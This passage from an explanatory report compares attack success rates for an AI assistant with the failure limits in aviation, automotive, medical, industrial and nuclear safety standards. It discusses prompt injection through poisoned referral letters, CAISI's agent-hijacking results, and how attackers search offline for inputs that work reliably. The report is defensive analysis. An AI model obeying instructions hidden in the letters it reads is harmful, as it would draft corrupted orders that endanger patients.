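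Goldman and Tsotsos describe an exception in which X-ray images change little from year to year, so all the images one hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of those it will take later. The medical director could use a year of ordinary referral letters in the same way to get a sound estimate of how often the assistant makes mistakes when no one is attacking it, but she has no comparable archive to represent next year's attacks.

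### An attacker who searches for the exception

Suppose the hospital overcomes all these difficulties. Its testers draw 30,000 letters at random from every kind of attack they can think of, a judge that makes no mistakes checks the results, and no attack succeeds. They can then say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such letters work.

The statistical bound is valid for letters drawn in the same way, but an attacker has no reason to draw letters at random. Suppose 1 in 20,000 such letters works. The hospital then had a 22 percent chance of seeing no successful attacks in its test. An attacker who practices on a copy of the assistant, at one cent per attempt, will spend $200 on average to find a working letter. If the assistant responds consistently, that letter will then work at the hospital nearly every time. The hospital can use the bound to estimate roughly how much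 a blind search costs, but the chance that a carefully chosen letter succeeds could still be close to 100 percent.

A real attacker's search also takes less effort than a blind one, because the attacker learns from near misses, and it can reach attacks that the testers didn't imagine. CAISI's 11 percent was a fair measurement for the attacks that existed at the time, but further tests with those attacks would not have revealed the 81 percent, however many were run.

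A valid result goes out of date as attackers find new methods. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests therefore have to keep changing, and Gray Swan has continued its competition for this reason. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a developer that takes part in Gray Swan's tests, lists rounds up to August 2026.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can show that a defence is broken but can never prove that it is robust. The best evidence of robustness a test can produce is a serious attack that failed. They therefore recommend giving human attackers full details of the defences, which makes a failed attack more convincing. An assistant that fails 10 percent of the time against such attackers may well be safer than one that fails 1 percent of the time against a fixed list of attacks.

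## What failure rates do high-assurance industries accept?

Even if the medical director trusts her test result, she still needs a limit to compare it with. Aviation, carmaking and the process industries have used such limits for decades. Most of these limits cover unintentional failures, and nearly all are far stricter than 10 percent.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers express these limits in two ways. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may stand open for years and matters only when the pressure gets too high, so the most useful measure is its probability of failure on demand (PFD). A car's power steering is in use whenever the car is moving, and a failure at any moment could be dangerous, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour.

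IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, sets failure limits for each of its safety integrity levels (SILs). It limits the probability of failure per demand for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and the rate of failure per hour for all others. Goldman and Tsotsos list the upper limits.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
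| SIL 4 | below 1 in 10,000 | below 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | below 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | below 1 in 100 | below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 1 | below 1 in 10 | below 1 in 100,000 |

The two columns roughly agree for a function that the plant needs once a year. If the function fails on one demand in ten, it fails about once in ten years, which is close to one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

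An attack success rate (ASR) is comparable with the middle column only if each attack counts as a demand. Each poisoned letter is then a demand on the protective function, which is the assistant's ability to ignore hidden instructions. On that reading, an ASR of 1 percent is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, 10 percent is the upper edge of SIL 1, and 15 percent is outside every level. BSI's draft of the standard's next edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, excludes any single system that can make a risk tolerable by itself while performing below SIL 1, so in effect a function that fails 15 percent of the time is too weak to count as a safety function.

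But the hospital in the earlier example receives 200 poisoned letters a year, not one, so the hourly column is the right one:

failures per hour = attacks per year × ASR ÷ 8,760

At an ASR of 10 percent, the assistant drafts 20 corrupted orders a year, or 0.0023 an hour. That is about 230 times the limit for SIL 1. The next table shows the highest ASR that would keep the assistant within that limit without relying on anyone to check its orders.

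| Poisoned letters a year | Highest ASR within the hourly limit for SIL 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.88% |
| 200 | 0.044% |
| 2,000 | 0.0044% |

The hospital cannot control how many poisoned letters arrive, so an assistant that stays within the limit this year could exceed it next year even if its software does not change.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation's best-known limit is one catastrophic failure in about a billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill people on board. The limit applies to each way the aircraft's systems could cause a catastrophe. For the aircraft as a whole, Goldman and Tsotsos give a target of one failure in 10 million flight hours.

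Regulators derived both numbers from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which gives one system-related catastrophe in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could each destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them:

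1 in 10 million hours ÷ 100 possible failures = 1 in 1 billion hours for each

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would experience any one of these failures about once in 333 years.

The limit applies to a function, such as controlling the aircraft's pitch, so no single computer or pump has to meet it alone. If two independent channels can each perform the function and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. That calculation only works if nothing makes both channels fail together.

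Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers give software a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) matches these levels with approximate failure rates.

| Worst effect of a failure | Software level | Approximate limit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million |
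| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | E | No limit |

Autopilots and electronic flight controls belong to levels A and B. Lohn calculated that even Level D would require an image classifier that processes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, to be right 99.999997 percent of the time. The best classifiers in 2020 were wrong on more than one in 100 pictures in a standard test, without any attacker. Lohn concluded that AI's main problem in such systems was its reliability, more than the difficulty of testing it.

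The calculation is pessimistic because it counts every wrong classification as a failure of the whole system. A car or aircraft usually captures many successive images of the same object, so it can correct a single mistake. But an altered road sign stays in view for the whole approach, so an attack can cause the same mistake repeatedly.

### From a crash to a test distance

Carmakers start from the crash that a fault could cause. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers rate each dangerous event on three scales:

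- severity, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive
- exposure, from 1 if the car is very unlikely to be in the situation to 4 if it is highly likely
- controllability, from 1 if the driver can easily prevent harm to 3 if this is difficult or impossible

A table in the standard converts the ratings into a level. Lohn reproduces it, and its entries follow a simple sum:

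severity + exposure + controllability = 10 for ASIL D, 9 for C, 8 for B and 7 for A

A hazard with a lower total needs no ASIL. ASIL D hazards include an airbag inflating by itself and some failures that make a car steer by itself. Losing a camera or the brake lights is ASIL B, and losing both rear lights is ASIL A. In Lohn's comparison, ASIL D corresponds to about one failure in 100 million hours and ASIL A to one in a million hours.

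A fault that matters only in rare situations gets a lower exposure rating, which lowers its level. For example, a fault that would probably kill the driver, who could do nothing about it, is ASIL D if the situation is common but only ASIL A if the situation is very rare. ASIL A allows about 100 times as many failures. As with the bedside device's rare trigger, the lower level no longer applies if an attacker can create the situation, and the engineer would have to rate exposure at 4.

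ISO 26262 does not state how much risk is acceptable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, point out that it also doesn't state how much each required measure reduces the risk. Leaving this open worked for driver assistance because a driver could overrule the system, and the driver's ability served as an unstated standard of acceptable risk. A self-driving car has no such reference, so EU rules for automated driving require the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria and derive its test targets from them.

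ISO 21448 provides a method for doing this. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as when an emergency braking system mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and stops the car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the standard's example, in which the hazard is unnecessary braking and the likely result is a rear-end collision.

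The manufacturer begins with accidents that society already experiences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. The average distance between collisions is:

600 billion km ÷ 300,000 = 2 million km

Under the acceptance criterion, the system may brake unnecessarily no more often than people cause rear-end collisions, so at most once in 2 million kilometres. A manufacturer that wants a safety margin can halve this limit to once in 4 million kilometres.

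The manufacturer then turns the criterion into a test target. If unnecessary braking occurs independently and at a constant average rate, the rule for clean tests applies again. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below the limit, test cars must cover about three times the distance without braking unnecessarily even once:

3 × 4 million km = 12 million km

The benchmark is strict because many unnecessary stops do not cause a collision. It is also generous, as Betschinske and colleagues note, because it assumes the system can prevent every rear-end collision that people cause, which it cannot. For more highly automated cars, the same calculation gives test distances too long for any manufacturer to drive.

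An attacker can invalidate a result like this without changing anything in the car. The fake STOP signs that Ma and colleagues tested in a simulator made the car stop unnecessarily in every run, which is the same hazard. Suppose someone puts a similar pattern beside a road that 2,000 cars of one model use each day, and only 10 percent of them stop. The pattern would cause 200 unnecessary stops a day. Cars that just met the criterion would take 800 million kilometres to make that many by chance. The 12 million kilometres of testing could have revealed the problem only if someone had put such patterns along the route.

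### Worn parts and faulty designs

A serious objection to placing an ASR on these scales is that the failure rates were written for random hardware failures, while an attack exploits a systematic weakness.

The usual calculation of a valve's PFD shows how closely the number depends on wear. A valve may fail without anyone noticing, and it then stays broken until the next inspection. On average, an undetected fault has existed for half the time between inspections, so for small values:

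PFD ≈ rate of hidden failures × time between inspections ÷ 2

A valve that fails in this way once in a million hours, with an inspection every year, has a PFD of about 0.44 percent, which meets the limit for SIL 2. If the plant inspects it twice as often, the PFD halves. Testing the hospital's assistant twice as often has no similar effect, because the tests do not repair anything and an attack that worked yesterday will probably work today.

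For this reason, the standards control software faults mainly through how carefully people develop and check the software. According to Lohn, DO-178C warns that nobody can quantify the likelihood of software errors as they can for random hardware failures. The US military's system-safety standard similarly rejects using historical data to determine how likely a software function is to fail. IEC 61508 calls this side of the work systematic capability. According to BSI's copy of the draft software part, the required techniques for specifying, writing and testing software become more demanding as the required capability rises. In aviation, for example, testers of Level A software must show that each condition in a program's decisions can affect the outcome by itself.

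A developer therefore cannot claim SIL 1 by measuring an ASR of 5 percent, because that number provides none of the evidence about design and development that the standard requires. The same objection applies to the hourly rates that Lohn assigns to software levels. He concedes that treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice, but he uses the rates anyway because AI designers need "a rough guidepost" to the reliability that such systems need.

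There is a better defence of the comparison. The PFD limits also describe how much of a plant's safety can rest on one function. Suppose a reactor would explode once in ten years without protection, and its owner wants no more than one explosion in 10,000 years. The protection has to reduce the frequency a thousandfold:

required PFD = 1 in 10,000 years ÷ 1 in 10 years = 1 in 1,000

If one function stops nine dangerous events in ten, it reduces their frequency tenfold, and other measures must provide the remaining hundredfold reduction. This calculation is the same whether the function fails because of a worn spring, a programming error or a forged letter.

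So an ASR can show that a function is too weak for the job, but not that it is good enough. Even showing that it is too weak requires an ASR measured with capable attackers. In CAISI's tests, the earlier attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time, which would imply that the agent reduced successful hijackings about ninefold. Later attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time, which implies a reduction of less than a quarter.

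### Machine learning in the safety standards

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part discourages the use of AI at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above, which covers the more demanding functions, according to Sovrano and Masetti's *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022). The reasons include the difficulty of showing that the software meets its specification, has no built-in design faults and behaves predictably. The standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*.

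"Not recommended" is weaker than a prohibition, because a developer can still try to justify the choice to an assessor, but Sovrano and Masetti consider it a ban in practice. The rating first applies at the level where a function must fail on fewer than 1 percent of demands. An AI system with an ASR of 10 percent would therefore be too weak for every level where AI is not recommended, and would narrowly miss the requirement for the level where the standard is neutral.

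Sovrano and Masetti found similar restrictions in standards for railways, machinery, process plants, nuclear power and aircraft software. The only exception they knew of was ISO 26262, which did not mention AI. They thought these restrictions were holding back useful systems, such as fault detection in power plants, and expected IEC 61508 to be revised or replaced by 2024.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies because its revision is unfinished. Voting on the first part of the third edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association says it expects the new edition in early 2027.

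The BSI draft divides AI software into classes, following the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards published in an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has yet identified sufficient methods for class III. The draft applies its ordinary requirements to class I and adds those of a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for class II. A large language model seems unlikely to qualify for class I, because nobody can specify in advance the correct response to every possible letter.

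The technical report also explains why machine learning fits the older approach badly. If the training data lacks an important case, the model will get it wrong, and further training on common cases can make the model overlook rare but critical ones. If a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested. The report also has a section on malicious inputs, but as a technical report it sets no requirements.

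Road vehicles already have their own specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024. It covers the AI system's design, the measures developers can take during development and the data they use, so it too mostly concerns how people build the system.

Regulators in other kinds of transport have been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them, but left more independent systems for later. A draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, *Railway Applications*, gives examples of AI for uses that are not safety-critical.

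ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to fill the gap in the older standards, but it was still unfinished in the spring of 2026. The comment period on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, ended on 11 April (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). The first part will set requirements for three uses of AI: inside a safety function, as a tool for developing one, and in a system that a conventional safety function keeps safe (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*). In the last case, the limits in the SIL table apply to the conventional function, and the AI can fail more often as long as that function reliably prevents the harm.

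## How do high-assurance industries judge deliberate attacks?

Industries that set failure rates for worn parts have separate rules for attacks, and most of these rules don't use probability. Carmakers rate how hard an attack would be, medical device makers assess whether somebody could exploit a weakness, and nuclear operators start from a description of the attacker. None of these industries requires an attack success rate (ASR), although nuclear operators calculate something close to one.

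High-assurance industries need separate rules for deliberate attacks because protection against random failures may not stop an attacker. A lockstep microcontroller, for example, runs the same program on two processor cores and compares the results. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reports that researchers have disrupted such chips by deliberately inducing faults, even though the chips were certified for ASIL D, the strictest safety level for faults in cars.

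### Rating an altered road sign

ISO/SAE 21434 is the main standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Analysts who follow it list the ways an attack could harm road users and rate the impact of each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. They then trace the routes an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each as very low, low, medium or high. Impact and feasibility together determine a risk value from 1 to 5.

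The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open but gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five obstacles, so a higher total means a harder attack. A total of 0 to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low. The table applies this method, with illustrative ratings, to a pattern that makes a car detect a false road sign.

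| Obstacle | Range of points | Designing a pattern that works | Copying a published pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 17 (up to six months) | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 6 (one expert) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the car | 0 (public) to 11 (strictly confidential) | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
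| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made tools) | 4 (specialised) | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **0** |
| **Attack feasibility** | | **Very low** | **High** |

In a University of Michigan dissertation, Ghosh rated a similar attack, sticking tape on a traffic sign, in the same way as the last column. A layman can do it within a day, with public knowledge, no special equipment and unlimited opportunity. Ghosh rated the possible injuries as severe and combined the two ratings with a formula:

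risk value = 1 + impact × feasibility

Both scales run from 0 to 2, so the tape scores 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, the highest possible value. Ghosh presents these ratings as examples, and the standard allows other ways of combining them. The standard's own example is a matrix that gives a severe impact a risk value of 5 at high feasibility and 2 at very low feasibility, where the formula would give only 1.

If several routes lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the most feasible one. This fits what attackers have done in practice. Of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou reviewed, seven used an interface or procedure meant for maintenance, programming, startup or updates, while only four attacked a cryptographic calculation.

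The threat analysis has no equivalent of the exposure rating used for faults, so an analyst cannot discount the risk from an altered road sign on the grounds that drivers seldom see one.

The ASR is not one of the five obstacles either. It can still affect the total indirectly, because an attacker whose attempts usually fail has to make more of them. Breier and Hou treat the poor repeatability of some hardware attacks in this way, as extra time. Suppose that each attempt takes an hour and the attacker works day and night:

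average time to succeed = time per attempt ÷ ASR

| ASR | Average time to succeed | Points for time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 hours | 0 |
| 1% | 100 hours (about 4 days) | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 hours (about 6 weeks) | 17 |

An attack that is otherwise easy needs 14 points to leave the high band. If each attempt takes an hour, cutting the success rate from 10 to 1 percent adds one point and leaves the rating unchanged, while cutting it to 0.1 percent lowers the rating to medium. But if a program can make one attempt per second, an attack with a 0.1 percent success rate takes about 17 minutes on average to succeed. That adds no points, so the rating stays high.

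### Approval without a numerical limit

Carmakers have a legal reason to make these assessments. In countries that apply the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a new type of vehicle needs cybersecurity approval. The regulation defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm. It sets no maximum for the probability of a successful attack or for the attack success rate.

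The manufacturer must instead carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and test whether the protection works. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures, focusing on risks rated high in the assessment. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has left out a listed threat, failed to take proportionate measures, or tested too little.

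This gives the manufacturer's ratings much influence. If its analysts rate the altered sign as a low risk, a light precaution may count as proportionate and the authority is less likely to test it. The regulation limits this discretion by requiring authorities to share their assessment methods with one another, including the minimum performance they expect, before they first grant approvals. It also requires them to record each approval in a shared database, where other countries can examine it and object.

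A manufacturer must also keep its assessment current after the cars are on the road. At least once a year, it must report new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. Its certificate for managing cybersecurity lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. In May, a UN working party was considering proposals on the continued validity of approvals (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

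### Ratings that depend on the rater

The requirement to keep assessments current matters because an attack's feasibility rating can change even if the car doesn't. In the road-sign table, the first attacker needs months of expert work, but once somebody publishes a working pattern, anyone with a printer can use it. If the impact is severe, publication raises the risk value from 2 to 5 in the standard's example matrix.

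Breier and Hou found the same effect for hardware attacks. In one example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check a car's computer makes before accepting new software. The first attacker scores 27 points (very low feasibility). Someone who repeats the published attack on their own car, or on a spare part, scores 11 (high). A workshop employee with limited time scores 15 (medium), and a stranger who must remove and return the part unnoticed scores 21 (low). The same weakness can therefore receive all four ratings, depending on who attacks and what others have already published.

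Automation has a similar effect. Ghosh gave 18 points, or medium feasibility, to a malware attack on the software that identifies objects in camera images. The attack would take an expert about a month and require some restricted knowledge. If someone released a tool that let a layman carry it out within a day, the points for time and expertise would drop to zero, lowering the total to 8 and raising the feasibility rating to high.

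Analysts can also disagree about an attack at the same time. Ghosh regarded placing an object in front of a car's camera as just as easy as taping a sign. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rated the feasibility of using a specially crafted object as only medium, because the attacker needs physical access to the scene. Both judgements are defensible, because anyone can reach a roadside but designing an object that reliably fools the camera takes skill. Under Ghosh's formula, the medium rating lowers the risk value of an attack with severe impact from 5 to 4.

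The rating can depend more on the method than on the analyst. The simplest of the standard's three example methods uses only how the attacker gets access, and it rates every physical attack as very low. Another multiplies four weights from a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Breier and Hou calculated that a physical attack can score at most 0.91 on that scale, where anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An analyst who treats tape on a sign as a physical attack would assign a risk value of 2 with either of these methods, but 5 with the points method. That classification is debatable, because the attacker never touches the car.

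Specialists have also adapted the points method to particular attacks. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, left out the time factor because it did not fit attacks that exploit the camera's hardware. That factor can contribute up to 19 points, so removing it could move an attack from very low to high feasibility unless the analyst also adjusts the bands. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) considers it unreliable to rate a whole tree of possible attacks directly, and describes a program that rates each step and then combines the scores. This may make the ratings more uniform, but it does not make the underlying judgements correct.

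Breier and Hou propose a stricter rule, that analysts should rate an attack as if the attacker were copying a published method unless evidence shows that each new target requires fresh work. They should also give a component no credit for resisting attacks until a test or independent evaluation supports that claim. Describing a countermeasure would not be enough, because some have proved ineffective. This strictness makes sense for cars, which can stay in use for well over a decade while attack methods and tools spread.

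A feasibility rating can also serve as an acceptance criterion. Breier and Hou describe ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a planned supplement to the standard that introduces a targeted attack feasibility, the rating a manufacturer aims to achieve once its protections are in place. A target of "low" would give engineers a limit fixed in advance, but an attack published later could raise the rating of a car that had met its target above that limit.

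### Medical devices: could somebody exploit it?

US guidance on medical devices assumes that attacks will become easier. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the evidence manufacturers should provide before selling a device, including one that contains AI. Its recommendations are not binding, but US law requires cybersecurity information for many devices that can connect to the internet.

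Safety analysis of a medical device usually estimates how likely a failure is to harm a patient. The FDA considers this unsuitable for security because people can cause security failures on purpose, which makes them hard to predict. The agency concludes that neither past records nor models can provide a likelihood, a view it shares with critics of attack probabilities in terrorism research. The FDA instead recommends assessing exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a weakness in the device or the systems around it.

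Before launch, a manufacturer can either assume the worst case and add suitable protections, or justify a lower rating that will hold for the device's whole life. The second option is difficult because the guidance warns that a weakness is likely to become easier to exploit as the device ages. If a hired tester manages an attack today, the manufacturer should expect real attackers to become more capable of it. A new device should not contain any weakness that a US government list identifies as already exploited by criminals.

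Suppose testers send forged sensor readings to the bedside drip controller from the earlier example, and the device delivers a wrong dose in 10 of 100 attempts. Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer should treat the weakness as a reasonably foreseeable risk because a tester succeeded at all. An engineer who thinks in failure rates might instead enter 10 percent as the probability of harm, but the 90 failed attempts don't show that an attack is unlikely, even if they show that it is awkward to carry out.

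The FDA wants two separate but connected assessments, one for security and one for safety. For the drip controller, they might fit together like this:

1. The security team assumes that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter, block or replay messages, as the guidance recommends.
2. It finds that forged readings can change the dose and rates how exploitable this is.
3. It passes the wrong dose to the safety team as a possible cause of harm, and the safety team judges how badly a patient could be hurt.
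4. The manufacturer adds protections, such as authenticated messages and a fixed maximum dose, and both teams assess what remains.
5. The safety team checks that the protections have not created a new danger, such as a login screen that delays a nurse in an emergency.

The third step is the difficult one because the safety file normally includes a probability, which the FDA has ruled out estimating. The FDA asks each manufacturer to explain how it transfers security risks to the safety assessment and which acceptance criteria it uses, but does not prescribe a conversion method. A company could therefore translate "low exploitability" into "improbable" and reintroduce the estimate that the FDA ruled out. Assuming the worst case avoids this problem, but it requires protection against attacks that may never happen.

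Even so, the FDA accepts in its guidance that "no device is, or can be, completely secure". A remaining weakness does not automatically rule out a device, but the manufacturer has to account for it and cannot do so by citing only a low attack success rate.

### Aircraft: what could the attack cause?

Aviation puts more weight on the consequence. DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, sets out how aircraft manufacturers should deal with what the industry calls intentional unauthorised electronic interaction. The term covers malicious software and forged data that reach the aircraft's systems, but not bombs, hijackings or radio jamming, which come under other rules.

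The analysis starts from the safety assessment, in which engineers have already classified the effects of each function failing. The security team then works out whether someone could cause the same failure deliberately. The worse the effect, the more the manufacturer must reduce the threat and the more evidence it needs for its protections. A companion document, DO-356A/ED-203A, contains the methods, and another, DO-355A/ED-204A, covers security once the aircraft is in service.

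For example, suppose a forged message has a 10 percent chance of being accepted by the seat-back screens, and the same chance of being accepted by the computer that controls the aircraft's pitch. A false film listing would hardly matter, but a false pitch command could be catastrophic. Although the ASR is the same, the manufacturer could leave the first weakness alone but would need strong protection against the second. Meeting the flight-hour target for random failures would not provide that protection, because two pitch computers running the same software could both accept the same forged message.

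Starting from severity also makes the result more durable. A newly published attack can suddenly change a feasibility rating, but losing control of an aircraft remains catastrophic. Someone still has to judge whether the protections are strong enough for the threat, but the method prevents a manufacturer from dismissing a catastrophic attack just because it seems hard today.

### Industrial plants: who is the attacker?

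IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

| Security level | Means and skills | Resources | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse | – | – |
| 2 | Simple means, general skills | Low | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated means, skills specific to control systems | Moderate | Moderate |
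| 4 | Sophisticated means, skills specific to control systems | Extended | High |

The plant's owner divides the system into zones, such as the office network and the emergency shutdown system, and sets a target level for each. The standard specifies what protection each level needs. Level 1, for example, requires users to log in. Level 2 requires each person to have a separate identity. Level 3 adds a second form of proof, such as a code from a device, for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and level 4 requires it on every network.

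Security levels don't specify failure rates, unlike safety integrity levels (SILs). They also describe a system's security capabilities more than its measured resistance to attack, so a system may have every feature required for level 3 and still contain a programming error that lets an amateur break in.

The levels describe the attacker, which many published success rates do not. CAISI's 11 percent hijacking rate roughly corresponds to an attacker who uses ready-made methods, as at level 2, and its 81 percent rate to one with specialised skills, as at level 3. A plant owner who needed level 3 would therefore learn very little from the 11 percent rate.

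Choosing the target level still requires judgement, and attackers' motivation is an especially weak basis for it. A water company that nobody wanted to attack last year may become a target in a political conflict, even if its equipment hasn't changed. Automation also makes levels 2 and 3 harder to distinguish, because a person with general skills can run a tool that a specialist built.

### Nuclear sites: assuming that the attack happens

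Nuclear operators also start from a description of an attacker, called the design basis threat, but they then calculate the chance that an attack would succeed. A government agency writes the description, and the operator has to show that the site could defeat that threat.

The public part of the US version describes trained attackers who are willing to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, and may have help from an employee. They can attack through several entrances, use vehicle bombs or launch cyberattacks. The number of attackers and other details are secret. The description also limits what the operator must do, because US rules do not require a power plant to defend itself against an enemy state.

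Engineers then assume that the attack occurs and calculate the site's protection effectiveness:

protection effectiveness = chance of interrupting the attack × chance of defeating it once interrupted

To interrupt an attack, guards must reach the attackers before they finish, so the alarm must come early enough. In an invented example, intruders must pass a fence, a door and a vault wall to reach equipment they want to destroy. The guards need 300 seconds to arrive after an alarm.

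| Barrier | Chance that a sensor detects the intruders | Time the intruders still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 420 seconds |
| Door | 80% | 330 seconds |
| Vault wall | 90% | 120 seconds |

An alarm at the fence or the door leaves the guards enough time. An alarm at the vault comes too late, so its sensor does not count, however good it is. The intruders avoid interruption only if both of the first two sensors miss them:

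chance of interruption = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90%

If guards who arrive in time win 95 percent of the resulting fights, then:

protection effectiveness = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

chance that the attack succeeds = 100% − 85.5% = 14.5%

The result is a conditional success probability, like an ASR, and is just under 15 percent. But it depends heavily on details such as the guards' response time. If the guards took 40 seconds longer, or 340 seconds in total, an alarm at the door would also come too late. The chance of interruption would drop to 50 percent and protection effectiveness to 47.5 percent, so the attack would succeed more than half the time.

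Engineers rate the whole site by its weakest route. If attackers could also enter through a loading bay with a protection effectiveness of only 60 percent, the engineers use 60 percent because they expect attackers to find that route. Averaging the two routes would give about 73 percent, which is not accurate for either. Most published attack success rates (ASRs) are averages of this kind.

The inputs are also uncertain, because engineers can test a sensor thousands of times but must estimate the outcome of a fight from simulations and mock attacks. If the guards won all 20 mock attacks, the rule for clean tests would still allow a true loss rate of up to 14 percent. A real assault may also differ from an exercise that the guards know is coming.

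US rules have long required "high assurance" of protection instead of a published percentage, so the 14.5 percent in this example is not an official pass mark. Even if a regulator accepted such a figure, it would not justify the same rate for the hospital's assistant. People who assault a nuclear site risk death or prison and will rarely get a second chance, while someone who sends poisoned letters can try repeatedly with almost no effort or risk.

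### What a lower success rate would change

Although the methods use different scales, none lets a designer discount an attack because its triggering conditions are rare in normal use, and all require close attention to the worst harm that could follow. They differ in how much the assessment depends on the attacker. An aircraft manufacturer can classify a catastrophic effect without knowing who might cause it, while a plant owner has to specify an adversary before choosing a security level.

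The industries also differ in how much credit they give for a lower success rate. Suppose the maker of the drip controller cuts the success rate of forged readings from 10 to 5 percent. A carmaker's points would hardly change if attempts are quick. Under the FDA's approach, a tester could still exploit the weakness. In aviation, the effect would be just as severe. A plant's security level would stay the same because the improvement adds no required feature and the attacker has the same skills. Only the nuclear calculation would halve the risk from a single attack.

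The first four methods can therefore miss a real improvement. If only a handful of attacks occur, halving the success rate could save a patient's life, but a manufacturer that follows a points table has little incentive to halve it. The nuclear method counts the improvement, but it requires a written description of the attacker, an analysis of the weakest route and realistic exercises. The calculation means little without these, and developers who publish an ASR seldom provide all of them.

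## Why do biometric standards pass systems that some attacks defeat?

Biometric certification is the closest precedent for accepting attack success rates of up to 15 percent. Both it and the nuclear calculation produce a success rate, but only biometric certification has a published pass mark. A fingerprint or face reader can be certified even if about one fake in seven gets through.

### Counting the fakes that get through

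Testers present a fake of the owner's finger, face or voice to the reader and count how often it unlocks:

attack success rate = presentations of a fake that the reader accepts ÷ all presentations of a fake

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for passwordless login, calls this the impostor attack presentation accept rate. Google, which sets the rules for Android phones, calls it the spoof acceptance rate. Both rates cover the complete system, so a fake succeeds only if it resembles the owner closely enough and passes any check that the finger or face is real.

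FIDO and Google count presentations differently. Suppose a tester presents a fake 100 times, and the reader fails to register it 50 times, rejects it 45 times and accepts it five times. FIDO counts the 50 unregistered presentations as failed attacks, so its attack success rate is 5 percent. Google excludes them, so its rate is 10 percent. On the other hand, one presentation in a FIDO test can last up to 30 seconds and include several attempts, while Google counts each attempt separately.

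### The limits

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, version 2.2 (2021), limited the attack success rate to 15 percent for Level 1 and 7 percent for Level 2. Version 4.1 (2025) keeps both limits but divides each level in two. BioLevels 1+ and 2+ require a larger test of ordinary recognition errors, with 245 people instead of 25. FIDO Alliance's *Resource Documentation* listed version 4.1 as active in September 2025.

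Version 4.1 also covers remote identity checks, in which an app compares a selfie with the photo on a passport or driving licence. The Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security* gives Google's limits, which sort biometric readers into three classes, with Class 3 the most secure.

| Certificate or class | Limit for any single kind of fake | Limit for all kinds together |
|---|---|---|
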